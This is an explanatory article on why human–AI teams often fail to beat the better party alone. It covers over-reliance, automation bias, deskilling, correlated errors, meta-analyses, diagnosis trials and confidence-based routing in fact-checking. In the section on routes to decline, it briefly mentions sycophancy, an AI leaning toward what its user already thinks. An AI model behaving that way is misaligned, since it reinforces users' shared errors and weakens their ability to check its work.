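# Why human and AI teams drift from mutual correction into mutual confirmation

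## How a human and an AI can correct each other's mistakes

In a human–AI team, a person and an AI system work on the same task and produce a joint result. For example, a doctor and an image classifier may read the same scan, a fact-checker may consult a chatbot, or a programmer may review code that an AI agent has written. The argument for such teams is that people and AI systems often make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This advantage can shrink over time if people stop checking, or if the two come to give the same answers for the same reasons. They then mostly confirm each other's answers instead of correcting them.

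Researchers hold human–AI teams to two standards. The lower one, augmentation, requires the combination to beat the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. A doctor who gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right unaided and 84 with an AI's help meets this standard, even if the AI alone would have got 85. The higher one, complementarity, requires the combination to beat both the human alone and the AI alone, so this doctor and AI would need at least 86. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat complementarity as the goal of the whole field. This standard is hard to meet. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations beat people working alone but on average did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

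Five more terms describe what can go wrong.

- Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, including when one would have been right unaided. A doctor who had correctly judged a mole harmless removes it because the AI labelled it malignant.
- Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right, as when a nurse silences a correct alarm because the last ten were false.
- Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search and checking. A radiologist with this habit looks only at the regions the software has marked.
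- Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI: the system goes down for a day, and the radiologist finds fewer tumours than before it arrived.
- Mutual confirmation is a state in which each party mostly repeats or endorses the other's judgment, so shared errors go unchallenged. An analyst shows a forecast to a chatbot, the chatbot endorses it, the analyst grows surer, and both have missed the same flaw.

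*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes "appropriate reliance", which avoids both over-reliance and under-reliance. A person relies appropriately by following the AI when the person is wrong and the AI is right, and by ignoring it when the reverse is true. But nobody knows at the time which situation they are in.

### One hundred cases

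Suppose a human and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The human gets 80 right and the AI 85, and their errors are independent, meaning they coincide only as often as chance predicts. Both are then right on 68 questions (0.80 × 0.85 × 100) and both are wrong on 3 (0.20 × 0.15 × 100). Only the human is right on 12, and only the AI on 17.

The human and the AI disagree on 29 cases. If they could always tell which of them was right, the team would score 97. Siding with the AI every time settles 17 of the 29 correctly, so the team has to settle more than 17 correctly to beat the AI's score of 85. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give about 82.5, the average of their two scores, which is worse than using the AI alone.

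Now keep both accuracies exactly as they were and make the errors alike.

| Of 100 cases | Independent errors | Similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 78 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 13 |
| Disagreements | 29 | 9 |
| Score with every disagreement settled correctly | 97 | 87 |

The human still scores 80 and the AI still scores 85. But disagreements have fallen from 29 to 9, the ceiling has dropped to 87, and the errors that nobody flags have risen from 3 to 13, so the second party adds less value. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the answer is right. When the two agree, they are wrong about 4% of the time if their errors are independent (3 in 71) and 14% of the time if their errors are similar (13 in 91).

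The second team would probably feel like the better one to its members, since it argues less. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, build their model around a similar mistake called correlation neglect: people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information, although both rest partly on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI have both read the same misleading patient history, the doctor then counts it twice. The team can't detect the problem by measuring complementarity as it works because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, complementarity can only be computed once the right answers are known.

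Humans and AI share some mistakes but not all. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They compared the most common answer of three raters with the answer from Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The humans were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a judge who always picked the right answer when one of them had it would have reached 78.0%. Both were wrong on the other 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Each could therefore have corrected some of the other's mistakes. However, the researchers chose tasks that a screening model got wrong at least 30% of the time, so there should be less room for correction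 on work that AI already does well.

They then gave raters help, in one version by having the model offer up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing which it favoured. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. However, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right. Per 100 questions, the number that only the humans got right fell from about 13 to 7, shared errors rose from 22 to about 28, and the ceiling fell from 78 to about 72. This is the shift from the left column towards the right one, seen in real people with almost unchanged accuracies. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions and did not establish that the assistance caused the difference. In a second version, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and pre-filled those it was confident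 about. Human accuracy with this help was similarly lower on the questions Gemini got wrong, at 21.8% compared with 36.2%, even though overall human accuracy rose to 64.5%.

To benefit from each other's correct answers, a human and an AI need a way to settle disagreements. The usual way is to believe whoever is more confident. That works only if confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and AI systems of equal accuracy differ in this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time. It scored each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AI with an AUC 0.1 higher brought the joint result about two percentage points further above the better single party. Shi and colleagues had less success when they tried 260 set-ups for choosing between human and AI answers, including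 confidence-based routing, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and humans decide the rest. Even with the best-scoring rule picked for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

### How different the two accuracies may be

The two parties in the 100-case example have similar skill, but combining their judgments can stop helping when one is much more accurate than the other. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how large that gap in accuracy can be. The limit depends on how correlated the two parties are.

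Steyvers and colleagues used 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each blurred with four levels of noise. In their experiment, 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, trained to different degrees on the noisy pictures, classified the same set. A statistical model then combined the answers of any two classifiers, weighting each by its confidence and track record. By the researchers' own definition, a human-machine pair shows "complementarity" when it outperforms both a pair of humans and a pair of machines.

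In their model each party has a signal, the amount by which its confidence in the right label stands out from the noise. Call the weaker party's signal divided by the stronger's *t*, and the correlation between human and machine confidence *ρ*. If the two are equally noisy, the mixed pair beats two of the stronger kind when

(1 + *t*² − 2*ρt*) / (1 − *ρ*²) > 2 / (1 + *ρ*ₛ)

where *ρ*ₛ is the correlation between two members of the stronger kind. Take the values that Steyvers and colleagues used for their own prediction, 0.33 between human and machine and 0.62 between two humans. A machine weaker than the human is then a better partner than a second human only if its signal is at least 79% as strong as the human's. If human and machine were uncorrelated, 48% would do. The band of permitted difference is wide when errors are independent and narrows as they become alike, and even at zero correlation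 it has an edge.

The same formula gives the gain over the better party working alone. This gain is proportional to (*t* − *ρ*)², so it shrinks to zero as *t* falls to *ρ*. At that point the weaker party's judgment is the stronger party's plus noise, so it adds no information to the stronger one. All of this assumes that whoever combines the judgments knows how reliable each party is and weights them perfectly, which a tired person at a screen does not do.

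In the photograph experiment, the correlation was about 0.4 between humans and machines, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Those networks are now old, but language models show the same pattern. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so a human was still a more useful second opinion than another model.

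Later theory supports the same conclusion and is more pessimistic about teams. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a cut-off in error correlation above which no rule based on the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. The paper's simple formula for the cut-off holds only when both parties are barely better than chance, so it can't be used for a team whose members are 80% and 85% accurate. The analysis also leaves out discussion, through which two parties may reach an answer that neither began with. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on real-world forecasting questions and found that they do not naturally meet the conditions for a gain. Prompts meant to make a model err on different questions from people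 had little effect.

### The worry in older automation research

Decades before language models, engineers and psychologists had seen human checks on automation weaken. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had automated normal running and left the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it came. She argued that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, since people build it by acting and seeing what follows. Operators must then take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on operators who had learned by hand, and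 that the next generation would lack that experience.

Monitoring the computer is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The company also installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding well, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The paper's remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them a simulator. Bainbridge also concludes that the most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may require the most spending on training.

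Operators do not always trust the machine. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the staff would switch the process to manual. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures, misuse and disuse, and both terms are still in use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, which they commonly traced to false alarms. These are often frequent because designers overlook how rare real faults are. If one reading in 1,000 signals a real fault, and the alarm catches it but also sounds on 5% of the healthy readings, about 50 alarms in every 51 are false. It is reasonable for operators to learn to ignore such an alarm, but they will then also ignore it when the fault is real.

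*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the experiment that established automation bias in the literature, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the full design. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

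When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65%), even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

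The abstract of the 1999 article leads with the better performance of the unaided group, and a trade-press account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), drew a bleak conclusion from the same error rates. Both leave out that the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid prevented many slips on the 88 events where it worked. The team therefore met the lower standard, augmentation. But the aid alone would have been right on 88 events, so the students did almost no better than the aid, even though they also had flawless instruments.

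In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as individuals, and that neither an instruction to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a measurable difference. Training that explained automation bias and its two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though they later stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. More recently, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in work with modern AI in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*.

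### Four routes to decline

A team can lose its advantage in four ways, and the 100 cases help to keep them apart, since each way changes different numbers.

People may check less. The human in the example could still get 80 right alone but now accepts the AI's answers without checking them. The team scores 85 and gets wrong the 12 cases that only the human would have got right. The human's skill is intact, so they would score 80 again without the AI. Skitka's students fit this pattern, since the unaided group responded to 97% of the events that the aided group often missed.

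People may lose skill, as Bainbridge feared. If the human's unaided score drops from 80 to 60 and errors stay independent, the cases that only the human gets right fall from 12 to 9, and the pair must now settle more than 34 of 43 disagreements correctly to beat the AI. This decline can look like progress if the AI's benefit is measured as the gap between assisted and unaided scores. In Heydari's example, a team's assisted score falls from 90 to 85 while the person's unaided score falls from 80 to 70, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. An unaided test reveals the lower skill, but measuring how much of the loss is due to the AI requires a comparison group that never had it.

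The human's and the AI's judgments may become more alike, which is the step from the left column of the table to the right one. People may absorb the AI's way of seeing a case, or the AI may lean towards what its user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Each party's accuracy can stay the same while this happens, so detecting it requires checking whether they increasingly get the same cases wrong.

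One party may also become so strong that the other has little to add. Suppose the AI improves from 85 to 95 correct answers out of 100, while the human stays at 80 and their errors remain independent. They now disagree on 23 cases, and the human is right on 4 of them. The work is better than before, and neither party has become careless or forgotten anything. But the pair beats the AI alone only if it settles at least 20 of the 23 disagreements correctly. If the human settled them no better than a coin toss, the team's expected score would fall from 95 to 87.5.

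## What 106 experiments show about when the combination wins

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, describe an original experiment, and report how well the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. This excluded the many studies that tested whether an AI helps people but didn't test the AI alone. The initial search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 comparisons.

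For each comparison, the researchers took the combination's average score and subtracted the average of whichever party did better alone. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of participants' scores, so that accuracy rates and errors in dollars could be compared. The result is an effect size called Hedges' *g*. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the better party.

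On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It outperformed the human alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The average team therefore achieved augmentation but not complementarity (Vaccaro and colleagues' term is "synergy").

Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy. Adding a person to an AI did not clearly make things worse overall, since the combination was ahead of the AI alone by 0.30, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The average team did worse than the better party for its task, but picking that party every time would require perfect foresight.

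### Where the combination won and lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, features of an experiment that are associated with better or worse results. The table shows the combination's effect size relative to whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

| Type of experiment | Comparisons | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
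| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI explains its output | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| AI shows its confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

What mattered most was whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. Teams outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. People still improved more on their unaided performance when the AI was stronger than they were (by 0.74) than when it was weaker (by 0.40).

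An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, suggests why. Participants from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify photographs of birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews, little better than guessing, and on 81% of the birds. With the AI's advice, they were right on 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and on 90% of the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

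The method from the 100-case example gives a rough estimate of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If errors were independent and people never changed an answer that matched the AI's, human and AI would have disagreed on about 48 in 100 reviews, and people must have settled about 60% of those correctly. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69% correctly. Under the same assumptions, they would have disagreed on about 36 in 100 bird cases, and people must have settled about 86% of those correctly. A person who knows birds can see when the AI has got one wrong, while someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging the AI's advice about reviews.

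This explanation is a hypothesis, as Vaccaro and colleagues make clear. A simpler factor may also contribute. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so a human who was weaker than the AI could still overrule it. Nobody can tell from these data what would have happened if the stronger party had always made the final decision.

The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, estimated from only 34 comparisons, was not. Creation tasks here are those with an open-ended response, such as writing a text or making an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, makes a stronger claim, listing summarising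 social media posts among the tasks where collaborations often beat both people and AI working alone. But in one experiment the paper describes, people summarising posts scored 5.8 out of 7 alone and 5.5 when they edited an AI's drafts.

Explanations and confidence displays made no clear difference, although researchers had studied both extensively. Only three experiments, with four comparisons, divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The average effect was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) was too wide to support a conclusion. One of the three was the summarising experiment. In another, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient before the AI made its assessment. Together they reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The third used a form of confidence-based routing, in which an AI kept the images on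 which it was more confident than it predicted a person would be and passed on the rest. This pair scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues found no such gain from routing in their 260 set-ups.

The results also varied with the date and the type of model. The average effect was −0.56 for 2020 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. It was −0.59 in experiments with simpler statistical models and −0.02 in those with deep neural networks. Later experiments may have used different models and tasks, and the researchers tested each factor separately, so they can't show which one matters.

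### Thirty cases and no answers

The experiments may have made complementarity hard to reach. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what participants could learn. In the typical study, participants had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and they never found out whether their answers were right. Under those conditions, they couldn't discover that the AI was poor at one kind of case and excellent at another.

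Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that revealed the right answers. In those conditions, the combination averaged 0.12 above the better of the human and the AI alone, compared with 0.17 below elsewhere, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The contrast was sharper when the AI gave explanations. The average was then −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without the right answers and 0.30 with them, though the second interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Explanations could therefore show little overall effect because they hurt without feedback and help with it. An explanation can persuade people to accept an answer, and they need to see outcomes to learn when to trust it. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways.

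Short sessions also limit what the meta-analysis can show about drift. It measures how well people work with AI systems they have just started using, and most experiments ended before anyone could grow careless or lose a skill. It also provides little information about language models, because the search for studies stopped seven months after ChatGPT's release. Nearly every system used the AI as an advisor, so the average mostly reflects that arrangement. It provides almost no information about alternatives such as showing people evidence without a conclusion, or combining judgments that the person and the AI made independently.

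### The newer experiments

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis as new work appears. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

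The shortfall has therefore persisted despite the change in technology, and the estimate is slightly larger than before. But the estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because the rest lack a score for the AI alone. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20.

The newer data more strongly support dividing the work. Experiments in which the human and the AI handled different sub-tasks had better results relative to the better of the two alone (*p* = 0.031) and to the human alone (*p* = 0.005). Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone, which the 2024 study had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these findings as leads for controlled experiments, because they tested many features one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand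 at each stage of the automated pipeline. A second agent, built on a different company's model, matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers.

### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

Poor human judgment is only part of the difficulty. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining the parties' answers can go wrong even when each party judges its own reliability perfectly.

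Each party gives a probability that the answer to a question is yes. The probabilities are calibrated, so among all the cases to which a party gives 80%, 80% turn out to be yes. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a single yes or no, for instance by averaging them or following the more confident party. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate party in any setting. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Any other rule will, in some setting, do worse than every party alone.

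They prove this by constructing such settings. In this example, built the same way, a doctor and an AI assess 110 imaginary patients for an illness.

| Patients | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Truth | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 100% | Ill | Right |
| 5 | 100% | 33% | Ill | Right |
| 10 | 80% | 33% | Healthy | Wrong |
| 40 | 100% | 80% | Ill | Right |
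| 5 | 33% | 100% | Ill | Right |
| 10 | 33% | 80% | Healthy | Wrong |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the AI gives 50 patients an 80% probability of being ill, and 40 of them are. Each party alone correctly classifies 95 of the 110 patients. Following the more confident party gets only 90 right, as does averaging the two probabilities. Both rules fail on the 20 patients who get 80% from one party and 33% from the other. A party's 80% is accurate across all the cases where it gives that probability, but it can be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

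A clinic that had kept records of both parties' answers would notice that all 20 of these patients were healthy, and could then get all 110 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either independent errors or this kind of knowledge about how the two parties' answers are related. The statistical model of Steyvers and colleagues had learned such patterns from data, but a doctor who sees a probability on a screen usually has not. The exception for certainty suggests a more modest role for one party, which would correct only the other's obvious mistakes and leave the remaining decisions alone. Being 99% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because that figure too may be wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees.

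The theorem rules out a guarantee that combinations will succeed, but it doesn't establish how often they do in practice. It applies to yes–no questions scored by accuracy. If the score is instead the squared error of the probabilities, a simple average of the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known case of a capable AI failing to help its users is a trial of medical diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed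 next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between the physician groups was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. On this measure, physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly achieve even augmentation, though the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

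The comparison favoured the model somewhat. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave it, while the physicians had to work out their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. Clinicians had also gathered and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is a large part of a doctor's job. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

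Later trials were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about treating patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. They also took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant during acted consultations. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it.

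*From Tool to Teammate*, a study of 70 clinicians, tested a different way of working with AI. The clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group. The AI improved the clinicians' scores, but the combination did not outperform the AI alone. This pattern, called augmentation without complementarity, is the usual result in the meta-analyses when the AI is the stronger party.

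Pooling the medical trials has added little precision so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with a language model gained about 5 points (0.65 to 9.12). In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not consistently beat it.

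### Advanced chess

Chess shows what can happen to a human-AI team's advantage as the AI improves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. Humans and machines were then close in strength and made different mistakes. Computers rarely missed a short tactical sequence, while grandmasters were better at long-term planning. The computers also narrowed the gap between the players. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the advanced match ended 3–3.

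In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov later wrote that teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once, beating grandmasters who also had machines. Knowing when to question an engine's first answer mattered more than chess knowledge, and Kasparov credited the pair's skill at directing their computers to look deeper into critical positions.

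Engines then became much stronger than people. The best are now rated around 3,600, while the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two rating pools are separate, so the comparison is approximate, but under the standard formula a player rated 700 points lower can expect to score fewer than 2 points in 100 games. A grandmaster who overrules such an engine is now far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one, because engines stopped making most of the mistakes a person could catch, not because the players got worse. Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. They still look for improvements on the engine's suggestions, but most of their games at the top level end in draws.

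## Raters checking the facts in an AI's answers

An AI that beats people on average may still do worse than they do on the cases it finds hardest. If the AI is less confident on those cases, confidence-based routing can leave them to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using the task of checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true.

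The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, wrote in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater must check Gemini's statement that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The participants being tested had no such training. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants, and could research each sentence online.

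The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for sources for and against each one, and picked out the most relevant quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied about each claim and rated the whole sentence.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Confidence-based routing needs a numerical measure of the AI's confidence, so the researchers ran the same check many times and counted how often the results agreed.

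1. The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Its searches and reasoning varied from one run to the next.
2. A program discarded badly formed outputs, such as those with quotations that did not match the search results word for word. On average 33 remained.
3. The most common rating among these became the AI's answer.
4. The share of outputs with that rating became its confidence. If 30 out of 33 rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.91. With only two possible ratings, it could not fall below 0.5.
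5. If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's answer stood. Otherwise the answer came from a majority vote of the people who had rated the sentence, on average between five and six of them.

This rule sent 280 sentences, or 15% of the total, to people.

| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% | not reported |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
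| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The AI was much more accurate than people overall, but on the sentences where it was unsure, it was right about 169 times, while people's majority answer was right about 200 times. Those 30 or so extra correct answers account for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it meets the higher standard, complementarity. It arose because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's when the AI was unsure.

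Routing still leaves many of the AI's errors unchecked. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so no person looked at about 125 errors. Perfect answers on the other 280 sentences would have raised total accuracy only to 93.5%. Shi and colleagues later found a clear case of this problem in a test on whether a household robot should carry out a task. People correctly rejected 39 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted all five times it answered, so a rule based on agreement among Sonnet's answers kept the wrong answer for each of these tasks.

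Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, which makes the gain look larger than it should. They acknowledge that they should have set the threshold on separate data. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 0.62.

### What to show the raters

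Routing discarded everything the AI had found about the 280 doubtful sentences. The researchers therefore tested whether those findings could help human raters, even though the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. They compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a debate.

The groups differed in whether they saw the search results, the quotations selected as evidence, the reasoning about each claim, the AI's judgment of whether the sentence was accurate, and its confidence. Raters who saw the quotations also saw the search results. Where the researchers report a figure, the table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. Otherwise, it gives the direction of the effect.

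| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Judgment only | Better | No clear change |
| Judgment and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 84% | Worse |
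| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence without a conclusion was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and judgment did even better when the AI was right, but their overall accuracy was only 69.8%. This implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. They over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

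For every 100 doubtful sentences, the AI was right about roughly 60 and wrong about roughly 40. Showing raters only the evidence added about five correct ratings among the 60 and one among the 40. Showing them the evidence with reasoning and a judgment added about nine correct ratings among the 60 but removed six or seven among the 40, which cancelled most of the gain.

The ranking could reverse on easier material. Suppose each kind of help had the same effect on the sentences that the AI kept, where it was right 92% of the time, as it did on the doubtful ones. Showing the reasoning and judgment would then raise accuracy by about 12 points, while showing only the evidence would raise it by about 8. A company that tested both versions on all its data might choose the one with the judgment, then use it on the doubtful sentences, where it does the most damage. Jain and colleagues conclude that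 designers should test assistance on the cases that people will receive.

Showing raters only the evidence may work better because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who see only the quotations can reach their own conclusion without having to notice and overrule the AI's mistake. The researchers suggest that the evidence was often still useful when the AI's final judgment was wrong, but they did not check the quality of each step. Search results alone did not help, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI selecting the relevant quotations.

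The statistical support is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. The comparison between evidence and no help has a *p*-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons with the same unaided group. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other kinds of help. The *p*-values for over-reliance on outputs that combined reasoning and a judgment are below 0.001.

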